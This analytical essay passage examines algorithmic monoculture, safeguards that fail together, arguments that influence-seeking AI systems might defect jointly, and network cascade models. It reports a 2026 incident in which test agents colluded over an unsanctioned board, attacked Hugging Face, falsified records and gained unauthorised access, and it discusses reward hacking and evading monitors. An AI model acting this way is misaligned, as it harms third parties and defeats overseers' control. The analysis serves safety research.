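*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Economists and computer scientists mostly trace the formal argument to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that monoculture can do damage even without a shock that makes the shared algorithm fail.

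In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, which may contain a mistake. If both use recruiters, the second firm has a separate ranking, which may correct the first firm's error.

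Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is better than the recruiters, but both firms would make better hires on average if neither used it. At that level, each firm still does best to use the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the algorithm is much more accurate, that can outweigh the loss of a second opinion. But the result explains how a common cause of failure can build up without anyone being careless. No firm gains by giving up the better system alone, just as no firm in Kulveit and colleagues' account gains by keeping human oversight alone.

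Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with real résumés. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using a variety of models, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuited to the job. In another simulation, each firm could fill only one post. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work ended up at firms they liked better, because the favored applicants received more offers.

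*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms share an algorithm, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. That is reassuring about hiring in ordinary times, when a bad choice means one firm misses out on one good employee. It is much weaker evidence about a shared model operating in conditions its training did not cover, especially if the model's mistakes change the conditions everyone else faces.

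### A shared error in a simulated market

In a financial market, each trade moves the price that other traders see, so shared errors can accumulate. Ross and colleagues studied this.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Good traders should agree that an underpriced asset is worth buying, so they removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and measured the correlation in what was left. This correlation was higher for pairs of models that did better on each of two tests of general ability. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

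The variance of what was left was 0.021 for a single model. By the formula above, it would still be 0.010 for a very large group with the same average correlation, so adding models could remove only about half of it.

Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would be. A panel this small could also easily miss an effect of sharing a company. Kim and colleagues, with far more models, found that a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points. That is small compared with the agreement between models from different companies, so both studies suggest that buying from several companies would leave much of the common cause in place.

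Next, Ross and colleagues built a market with one asset, whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. As the share of AI traders increased, the price followed the true value more closely. This happened with each of three models, over five runs per setting. The AI traders' similarity did no harm here because they agreed on the right answer.

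Finally, they gave every AI trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the market's estimate of fair value was 25 to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When all the traders were AI systems, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone, whose mistakes tended to cancel out. All of the AI traders' orders had moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did with the false commentary, although it was the most capable of the three models on general tests.

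Together, the two markets are a small example of erosion that looks like progress. Each additional AI trader made the market more accurate when information was good, but also more vulnerable to a single piece of false information. Someone who watched only the good periods would have seen steady improvement and a reason to hand more of the trading to AI.

The false-commentary experiment had only three runs per setting, and its design may overstate how general the danger is. The messages told the traders what to do, so the result may reflect obedience more than a shared flaw in reasoning. Each market contained copies of only one model, so it is unclear whether a mixture of models would have resisted the messages. In a real market with many assets, a trader who ignored the messages could profit by buying at low prices, which would push the price back up. Ross and colleagues accept that real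 markets could dampen or amplify the effects, and that nobody knows whether the same pattern holds outside finance.

### Whether several safeguards could fail together

AI developers don't expect any one safeguard to be perfect, so they use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

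A common safeguard is to have one AI system check another's work, but a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the errors they share. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

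Dung and Mai asked the same question about methods for making AI systems behave well. They considered seven:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they rate highly.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, using written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
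- *Representation engineering*: researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed design that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to do, then trains better systems on the combined results.

For each method, they judged whether it might fail in each of seven conditions.

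| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept higher costs or worse performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
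| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

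Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to add to current systems, but all three might fail in the same five conditions. A developer who used all three might get little more protection than from one. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, since the only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but Dung and Mai think that competing companies are unlikely to pay for them.

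These are judgements rather than experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of the judgements are debatable. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as free of the risks of faked good behavior and collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both. They also left out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring a system in use, and these might fail in different conditions.

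Two safeguards can share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. For instance, both might be less reliable against a deceptive model but still catch different deceptions. To find out how often they fail together, researchers would have to run all the safeguards against the same difficult cases and count the cases that get past all of them, much as Chen counted the problems that every model got wrong.

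## Why influence-seeking systems might defect together

Christiano's argument that joint defection could happen has four premises:

- Training can produce influence-seeking systems.
- These systems behave well while good behavior gains them influence.
- Once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, the systems would gain more by defecting.
- A crisis supplies the moment.

Researchers can test the claims about training and good behavior on current systems. The claims about recovery and crisis describe a world that depends on AI far more than today's does. They rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and comparisons with human revolts.

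### Good behavior that depends on the circumstances

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described two ways training could produce systems that want to take control. One is *reward hacking*. Developers reward a system for measured results, and the system comes to aim at the measurement. It might flatter the people who rate it, or write code that passes their tests without working. A more capable system might falsify the records its developers would later check. In the most extreme case, many systems together take control from people, who can then no longer lower the systems' scores. The other way is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has some unrelated goal and scores well in training so that further training won't change that goal. Christiano thought both were plausible, but put the chances in the "tens of percent".

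Christiano's earlier argument relied on the claim that many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence. Researchers have tried to prove mathematical versions of this claim, but critics argue that the results are weaker than the argument requires. A reader of *What failure looks like* raised a more practical doubt in the comments. A program trained on a boat-racing game had learned to keep collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. The reader asked why it hadn't raced properly, since its developers might then have trusted it and left it running, which would have let it collect more items. One reply is that the program knew nothing about its developers, and Christiano's claim covers only systems that understand the world well. The reader doubted that more knowledge would make a difference.

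By 2026, some systems took account of how their work would be graded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which complex cheating became more common, including searches for hidden files and the grading code. Training then reinforced this behavior. This is good evidence that training can produce aims that developers didn't intend, at least for the length of a task. It is much weaker evidence of influence-seeking, because a system can cheat on a test without caring what happens afterwards.

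Penalizing influence-seeking systems for misbehavior might not correct them. If developers catch a system disabling a server and penalize it, the system could learn to leave servers alone, or it could learn to misbehave only where nobody will catch it. Either lesson would avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would favor. When an audience member asked whether AI systems might take over one country before the rest, he replied that impatient systems would cause small local failures, which could be useful evidence. But if developers simply trained those failures away, the systems might learn that any misbehavior has to be big enough to succeed.

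Current models behave very differently in different settings. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into computer infrastructure during a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. An influence-seeking system might behave better in a supervised product than in an internal test, but so might a system with no long-term aims if the product gave it clearer instructions. To tell the two kinds of system apart, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary what the system could gain by behaving well.

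### When defecting would pay more than cooperating

A simple rule shows why a system might cooperate for years and then stop. Let s be the value to the system of continued cooperation, w the value of a successful defection and l the value of a failed one. Let q be its estimate of the chance that enough other systems will join for the defection to succeed. Defecting is worth qw + (1 − q)l on average, and cooperating is worth s. If w is greater than l, the system therefore defects when

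q > (s − l)/(w − l)

With w = 100, l = 0 and s = 10, a system defects if it puts the chance above 10%. If s is 20, its estimate has to be above 20%.

The value of successful defection, w, is lower when people are better able to recover. Suppose s is 20, but people could quickly take back most of what the systems seized, so w is only 15. The system would then defect only if q exceeded 20/15, which is impossible because a probability can't be greater than 1. It cooperates even if it is certain that all the others will defect. As society becomes less able to recover, w rises. Once w passes 20, defection can be the better choice, and when w reaches 100, q only has to exceed 20%. The system's behavior can therefore change even though its aims stay the same, so years of good behavior are poor evidence of what it will do next.

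People can still recover, so nobody has observed this change. In 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be fine even if every system built with deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, turned against them at the same time. He also expected that even in futures that go well, AI systems will become able to take over by acting together, but only after people have good reason to believe that the systems won't try.

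The AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged the incentive argument in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He pointed out that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other and strengthen safeguards against it. In the rule, influence raises s, and punishment by other systems lowers l.

| Situation | s | w | l | Chance of enough others joining must exceed |
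|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake in the present order | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Larger stake | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Larger stake, and other systems punish a failed attempt | 20 | 100 | −100 | 60% |
| Very large stake | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Very large stake, with an even chance that people take it all back | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30% |

Ngo compared the systems to national leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at the same moment, but this isn't likely unless they have strong ways to coordinate and commit to a plan.

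Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that influence-seeking systems might not expect to keep their influence. If they predict that people will eventually coordinate to take it back, continued cooperation is worth less to them, as in the last row of the table. Dai added that a catastrophe might let them seize resources that people own, or lead people to give them more power in the hope of ending it, either of which would raise w.

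Dai also doubted that joint defection needs strong coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves. After the death of General Yuan Shikai, the republic's first president, warlords split the country into nearly independent states, as the Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* recounts. Asialink's *The return of the warlords* (2023) describes how their alliances kept forming and falling apart while they fought over customs revenue. So commanders who couldn't hold an alliance together still prevented anyone from ruling the whole country. Dai thought that most of today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, refrain from launching coups because they would gain nothing.

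The comparison supports Dai on coordination, but the commanders had an advantage that AI systems might lack. Each already had an army and could profit by holding one region, whatever the others did. An AI system that defected alone might be switched off.

Ngo answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. He thought it would be difficult for enough systems to coordinate against the opposition of others if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each were as powerful as a country. Suppose that s is 20 and that each system joins with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. If success takes three country-sized systems, each has a 64% chance of the other two joining, well above the 20% it needs. If success takes 21 company-sized systems, the chance that the other 20 all join is only about 1%, so defecting isn't worthwhile.

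Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually become powerful enough if alignment stayed unsolved. Ngo thought they probably would, but he was very unsure. It would depend, for example, on whether attack becomes easier than defence and on how many of the powerful systems are mostly aligned. Ngo was mainly questioning whether things would turn out badly in this particular way. Dai had pointed out that influence-seeking systems might never defect because they expected to end up controlling most of the universe anyway. Such a system has a very high s and keeps cooperating, but people lose almost as much. So if the systems never defected together, that would not prove that people had kept control.

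### How joint action can begin without a plan

Whether a system defects depends on what it expects the others to do. Christiano compared this to a revolt or a coup, in which two opposite situations can each sustain themselves. Defecting looks hopeless when every system expects the others to side with people, so none of them tries it, but nothing deters a system from defecting when they all expect the others to do so. He described three ways of getting from the first situation to the second. A war or another outside shock could make it harder for people to notice problems and respond. A few systems could start behaving strangely, which would make the rest think a loss of human control was more likely. Or some systems could tell the others that it was time to defect.

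A shock can make AI systems defect together even if they never communicate. Suppose each of 100 identical systems will defect only if it sees a greater than 20% chance of success. None knows what the others will do, so each treats every number of other defectors from 0 to 99 as equally likely. In normal times, a defection succeeds only if at least 90 systems take part. Each system sees an 11% chance that at least 89 others will join, so it cooperates. Then a war disrupts communications, and 70 systems become enough. The chance of success rises to 31%, and all 100 defect at once. A milder crisis that reduced the number needed to 85 would raise the chance only to 16%, and no system would defect.

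Real groups are more varied than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one member of a crowd. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. The two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in.

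The two crowds have almost the same average willingness to riot. Testing how AI systems behave on average might therefore reveal little about whether they would defect together. A small shock can also start a full riot despite the gap. If a passing stranger breaks a window too, there are two rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in, and everyone else follows.

The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike a government hide their views while opposition is dangerous, so nobody can tell how many others would join a protest. As more people protest openly, it becomes safer for others to reveal what they think, so a minor event can bring down a government that looked secure. Kuran discussed the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, and later applied the idea to the fall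 of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

An influence-seeking system would also have a reason to hide its aims, so systems on the verge of defecting together might look loyal. This makes Christiano's argument hard to refute by observing good behavior. But developers can put the same system into thousands of staged situations and compare its choices, which no government can do with its citizens. A capable system might still recognise the staging.

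Copies of one model may also predict each other more easily than human rebels can. A copy could consider what it would do in the same position, whereas a person has to guess what strangers will do. If the 21 company-sized systems in the earlier example are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that the other 20 join is 80%, rather than about 1%. Ngo's distinction between company-sized and country-sized systems then matters much less, because the copies act like one large system.

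Similarity can also help people, because if the shared model would refuse to defect, each copy can predict that the others will refuse. Copies may still choose differently because they have different tasks and information, and because their output is usually somewhat random. The more alike the copies are, the more likely it is that either nearly all of them defect or hardly any do.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

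The most detailed evidence of AI systems acting together against people's wishes comes from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company launched tens of thousands of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof.

Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another set up an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran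 code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Nobody had planned this. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help, and within a few hours over 50 agents had exchanged more than a thousand messages. Many others were stuck in the same way. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the practice programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. So a common cause, the impossible tasks, was already pushing many agents to cheat, and by communicating they turned their separate attempts into a joint one.

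The agents write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators some evidence of their motives. They already knew how to work out the secret code for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the code. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR used AI to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many agents going. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the code.

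The attack grew much as a riot does in Granovetter's model. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. Participation then rose quickly to over 90%, and agents that arrived later joined almost at once. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". But the others had also just learned that the attack could work, and this might have persuaded them even if nobody else had joined. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the test in a closed environment and telling some agents about the discovery but not how many others were taking part.

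Some agents didn't weigh the benefits for themselves. OpenAI describes one that had decided it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Joining in this way is easier than it would be under the decision rule, because the agent didn't need to estimate what the others would do. Restraint could also spread through messages. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

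Ngo argued that joint defection would need strong ways to coordinate. Within days, these agents had divided up the work, developed rules for pausing and vetoing actions, and started cryptographically signing some messages to prove who had sent them. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Much of this coordination worked badly, but it was enough for a large attack on a company. Agents overwrote each other's work, one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and another appeared to trust a signature without checking it.

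It is less clear whether it would have been enough against other AI systems policing the group, as Ngo expected. A few agents tried to stop the transfer of private data, and others refused to take part. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered alerting people and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Ngo's objection could still hold for systems whose job is to watch other systems. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but was not running them on this test. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

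About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so the incident offers some evidence about whether copies can anticipate each other. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and suggested that shared training might explain this. Two agents appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes. But the agents were working on similar tasks with similar tools, so different models might have reached the same solutions.

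Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results to find out something useful to the others. Many of them believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left. This fits the rule, since a low s makes defection more attractive. Another agent considered a risky experiment just before submitting its work. It put the risk of spoiling its result above 10% and the chance that the experiment would help below 5%, and decided against it.

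In other cases, agents helped the group without any benefit to their own task, and METR saw no sign of free riding. This matters because free riding usually makes revolts harder. The rule above assumes that a system which stays out gets s, whether or not the others succeed. Suppose instead that it gets c if the others succeed without it. The condition for defecting becomes

q > (s − l)/[(s − l) + (w − c)]

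With s = 20, w = 100 and l = 0, a system that could get 90 by staying out if the others succeeded would join only if the chance of success were above 67%, compared with 20% before. Systems that also value the group's success would be less tempted to stay out. The July agents' behavior suggests that copies of a model might act this way without being trained to be loyal to each other, although OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate on some tasks and thinks this may have carried over.

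None of this amounts to long-term influence-seeking, because the agents were trying to pass a test that would soon be over. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with records of their actions, and about 7% falsified parts of those records, apparently as small trials. They did this to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. A system seeking lasting influence would have the most reason to hide from people, because people can switch it off.

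Some evidence does point towards broader aims. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in gaining infrastructure or access credentials beyond what they needed for a particular answer. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period that METR examined, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A system seeking influence would do the same, but such access is also useful for cheating on a test, and nobody has shown that the agents wanted it for anything that would outlast the test.

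METR's findings about motives are also less certain than its counts of messages. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

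Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave her personal view in a separate post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She agreed that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to "play the long game", but she thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had focused on it. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until it controlled the company and the development of later systems. This is a forecast about what agents could do. For them to do it, their aims would also have to last much longer than those in July, which is the part of Christiano's argument with the least evidence.

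OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how important this was. They repaired the damaged service, which happened to erase the board, but this narrow repair left the larger danger in place, and agents had built a new board by 8 July.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", delayed some of its most advanced training, and began to require monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of its work. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. That training could have either of the effects Christiano described in 2023. Agents might learn not to join unauthorised agents, or to join them only where no monitor is running. A drop in unauthorised messages during monitored tests would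 be consistent with both.

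## How one failure spreads through a tightly coupled economy

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a cascade in which each failure pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Such a cascade could bring down an automated economy even if none of its systems had hidden aims. He expected people to make the cascade worse, both out of fear and because the incentives that normally guide them would break down.

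### A storm, a fraud filter and a power cut

Suppose a storm closes a region's main port, and an automated routing system sensibly sends thousands of trucks to a smaller port up the coast. That night the drivers buy huge amounts of fuel in towns where their companies have never bought any. The bank's fraud filter was trained on years of ordinary purchases, in which this pattern nearly always meant stolen cards, so it blocks the cards within seconds and the trucks stop.

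The power company's forecasting system was trained on ordinary evenings, when refrigerated trailers are on the road. Now thousands of these trailers are plugged in at a few depots. Demand overloads the lines, and automatic switches cut off several districts to protect the rest of the grid. Shops in those districts can't take card payments. People elsewhere hear about this and rush to withdraw cash and fill their tanks. These transactions also look like fraud, so the filter blocks many, which convinces more people that the banks are failing.

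Kasirzadeh describes two ways AI systems could amplify a disturbance, and the example contains both. The first is that one system's error becomes another's input, as when blocked cards distort the power forecast. The second is a feedback loop, in which the filter causes panic and the panic makes it block more cards.

The three systems share no flaw. They could come from different companies and run on different models, so the variety that protects against a common-cause failure would not have prevented this. A little slack might have given someone time to sort out the problem by telephone, for example if the trucking companies had kept two days' fuel at the second port or the bank had waited an hour before blocking large business accounts.

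### Why safety devices can make accidents worse

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined accidents in nuclear plants, chemical factories, aircraft and ships. He argued that some systems are bound to have a serious accident eventually, however careful their operators are, because they are both *tightly coupled* and *interactively complex*. In a tightly coupled system, the links between parts are so fast and direct that there is no time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly see or understand.

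A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they usually unfold slowly enough for someone to deal with them. A nuclear plant has both tight coupling and unexpected interactions, which place conflicting demands on the people who run it. Staff on site must be free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires rapid, rehearsed responses under central control.

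Perrow warned that safety devices can add to the complexity, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Engineers had added a zirconium plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. People may also run a system faster or with less slack because it has safety devices. In the storm example, the fraud filter and the automatic switches are safety devices, and each protects its own system by passing the trouble to another.

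Perrow's two properties are hard to measure and easier to recognise after an accident than before one. We also can't use them to work out how much coupling is too much. Three mathematical models allow more exact answers, though for much simpler systems.

### Why a network can look stable until it collapses

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) takes a crowd like Granovetter's and makes each member respond only to its neighbors in a network. If the members are firms, each one fails once a fraction φ of its neighbors have failed. When φ is 0.18, a firm with five neighbors fails if one of them does (20%), but a firm with six survives (17%). Watts calls a firm *vulnerable* if a single failed neighbor is enough to make it fail.

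A single failure can spread through a large part of a very large network only if

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

Here z is the average number of links per firm, pₖ is the share of firms with k links, and ρₖ is the chance that such a firm is vulnerable. The factor k appears because a failure is more likely to reach a firm with many links. If that firm is vulnerable, the failure can spread along its other k − 1 links. Dividing the sum by z gives the average number of new links along which each failure can spread. If this is above 1, a cascade can keep growing.

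Suppose firms are linked at random and each one fails once 18% of its neighbors have failed (φ = 0.18). A small initial failure can grow into a large cascade only if each failure causes more than one other on average. That average is 0.5 when firms have a mean of half a link, because the network is in fragments. It rises to 1.9 with three links, then falls to 1.3 with five and 0.3 with eight, when most firms can lose a neighbor without failing. Adding links therefore makes large cascades possible at first and later prevents them, with a calculated upper limit of about 5.8 links.

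Near that limit, a network can look safe when it isn't. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 links, slightly above the formula's limit, which is exact only for infinitely large networks. Of 1,000 initial failures, 999 died out quickly and one brought down almost the whole network. Nothing distinguished that failure from the others in advance. Once a cascade is large enough, even firms that could survive the loss of one neighbor fail, because they lose several.

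This kind of network produces hardly any medium-sized failures, so warning shots could be missing even if nobody had prevented them. A long record of small failures that didn't spread would be weak evidence of safety.

Extra links protect firms in this model because one failed neighbor matters less to a firm that has many. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that extra links help an infectious disease spread, because a single contact can be enough to pass it on. A shortage of parts might spread as Watts describes, but a false instruction that AI agents pass on to every agent they deal with would spread more like a disease. Variety can also make a network more vulnerable, since Watts found that cascades become possible in a wider range of networks when the members' thresholds differ more, even if the average threshold stays the same.

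### Why networks that need each other collapse abruptly

Watts's firms can replace one neighbor with another, up to a point, but a power station can't replace its control computers with more power stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other for different things. Each power station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the station for electricity.

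Suppose some power stations fail at random, along with their computers. A few of the surviving stations are now cut off from the main body of the power network, so they and their computers stop working too. This cuts off more computers, whose power stations then fail. The failures continue back and forth until nothing else is cut off or little is left.

Let p be the share of stations that survive the initial failure, and P the share still working at the end. If stations and computers each have an average of k links within their own network, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations reduce to

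P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a surviving station is connected to the main body of its network. It is squared because the station's computer has to be connected too. For a network that doesn't depend on another, the equation is the same without the square.

In interdependent networks with four links per station, 71% of the stations are still working at the end if 20% fail at first, and 37% if 38% fail. If 39% fail, almost none are left, because the working share drops from 31% to nothing at a threshold of 38.6%. A single network with four links per member would still have 54% working after an initial loss of 39%, and that share would fall smoothly to zero as the loss approached 75%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between the abrupt collapse of interdependent networks and the continuous breakdown of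 isolated ones.

A single network resists random failures better if a few of its members have very many links, because these members hold it together. In the model, the same design makes interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a well-connected computer may depend on a badly connected power station.

"Abrupt" here describes how much damage occurs, not how fast. Just past the threshold, the collapse takes many rounds, and Buldyrev and colleagues show that the number of rounds rises without limit as the initial damage gets closer to the threshold. Engineers could repair the damage between rounds if each round took a week, but not if each took a second. Tight coupling would make such a collapse too fast for people to respond.

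The model bears on whether partial outcomes can last, because with four links there is no final state in which between zero and 31% of the stations work. But this depends on every station needing a computer. Suppose only a quarter of the members of each network have a partner in the other, and the first failures strike both networks at random. The equation becomes

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))[0.75 + 0.25p(1 − e^(−kP))]

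The term in square brackets is the chance that a member has either no partner or a working one. With four links, the working share now falls smoothly and reaches zero only when two-thirds of the members fail initially. Manual controls at enough power stations could therefore make a sudden collapse gradual, without making any station less likely to fail initially.

### How the same links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

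*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that whether more lending between banks makes a crisis more or less likely depends on the size of the shock. Economists had disagreed about whether this lending makes a crisis less likely, by spreading losses more thinly, or more likely, by giving losses more routes to spread.

In a simplified example, ten banks each expect to earn 100 and must first pay 95 to outside creditors such as depositors, which leaves 5 to spare. Each bank also owes 60 to other banks, and other banks owe it 60. A bank defaults if it can't pay everything it owes, and we assume it can't sell its investments to raise money. One bank's earnings then fall by 40 in one case, or by 80 in another.

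| How the banks lend | Defaults after a shock of 40 | Loss to outside creditors | Defaults after a shock of 80 | Loss to outside creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each borrows equally from all nine others | 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Each borrows only from the next bank in a ring | 7 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each | 5 | 15 | 5 | 55 |

A bank hit by a shock of 40 uses its own spare 5 and leaves the other banks 35 short. If nine banks share this loss, each loses 3.9, which its spare 5 can cover. In the ring, the next bank bears all 35 but can cover only 5, so it defaults and passes on a loss of 30. Six banks default in this way before the loss is fully absorbed.

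A shock of 80 exceeds the ten banks' combined spare funds of 50. If the banks all lend equally to one another, the loss reaches every bank and all ten default. Splitting the banks into separate groups saves five of them, but only because the depositors of the bank that was hit bear more of the loss.

In general, the threshold is n(a − v), where n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes to outside creditors. Equal lending is the safest arrangement in the model below this threshold, but above it, equal lending is as bad as the ring, and no arrangement is worse.

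The formula also applies to Vredenburgh's example of banks that ran down their reserves until a crisis came. Suppose the ten banks lend equally and gradually reduce their spare funds. When each has 4.1 left, a shock of 40 to one bank causes only that bank to default, but when each has 3.9 left, the same shock causes all ten to default. If a common cause hits two banks at once, each shock needs to be only half as large to start a cascade.

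The shift is abrupt partly because a bank that falls slightly short on its debts defaults just as one with nothing does. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the shift is more gradual if banks can raise money by selling part of their investments. They also contrast debt with supply chains in which a factory that receives 10% fewer parts makes proportionately less. In such supply chains, the number of links doesn't matter in itself, and the main danger is that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. An automated economy would probably contain both kinds of link, since a warehouse can ship fewer goods but a payment either goes through or doesn't.

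### A worldwide collapse in 2040

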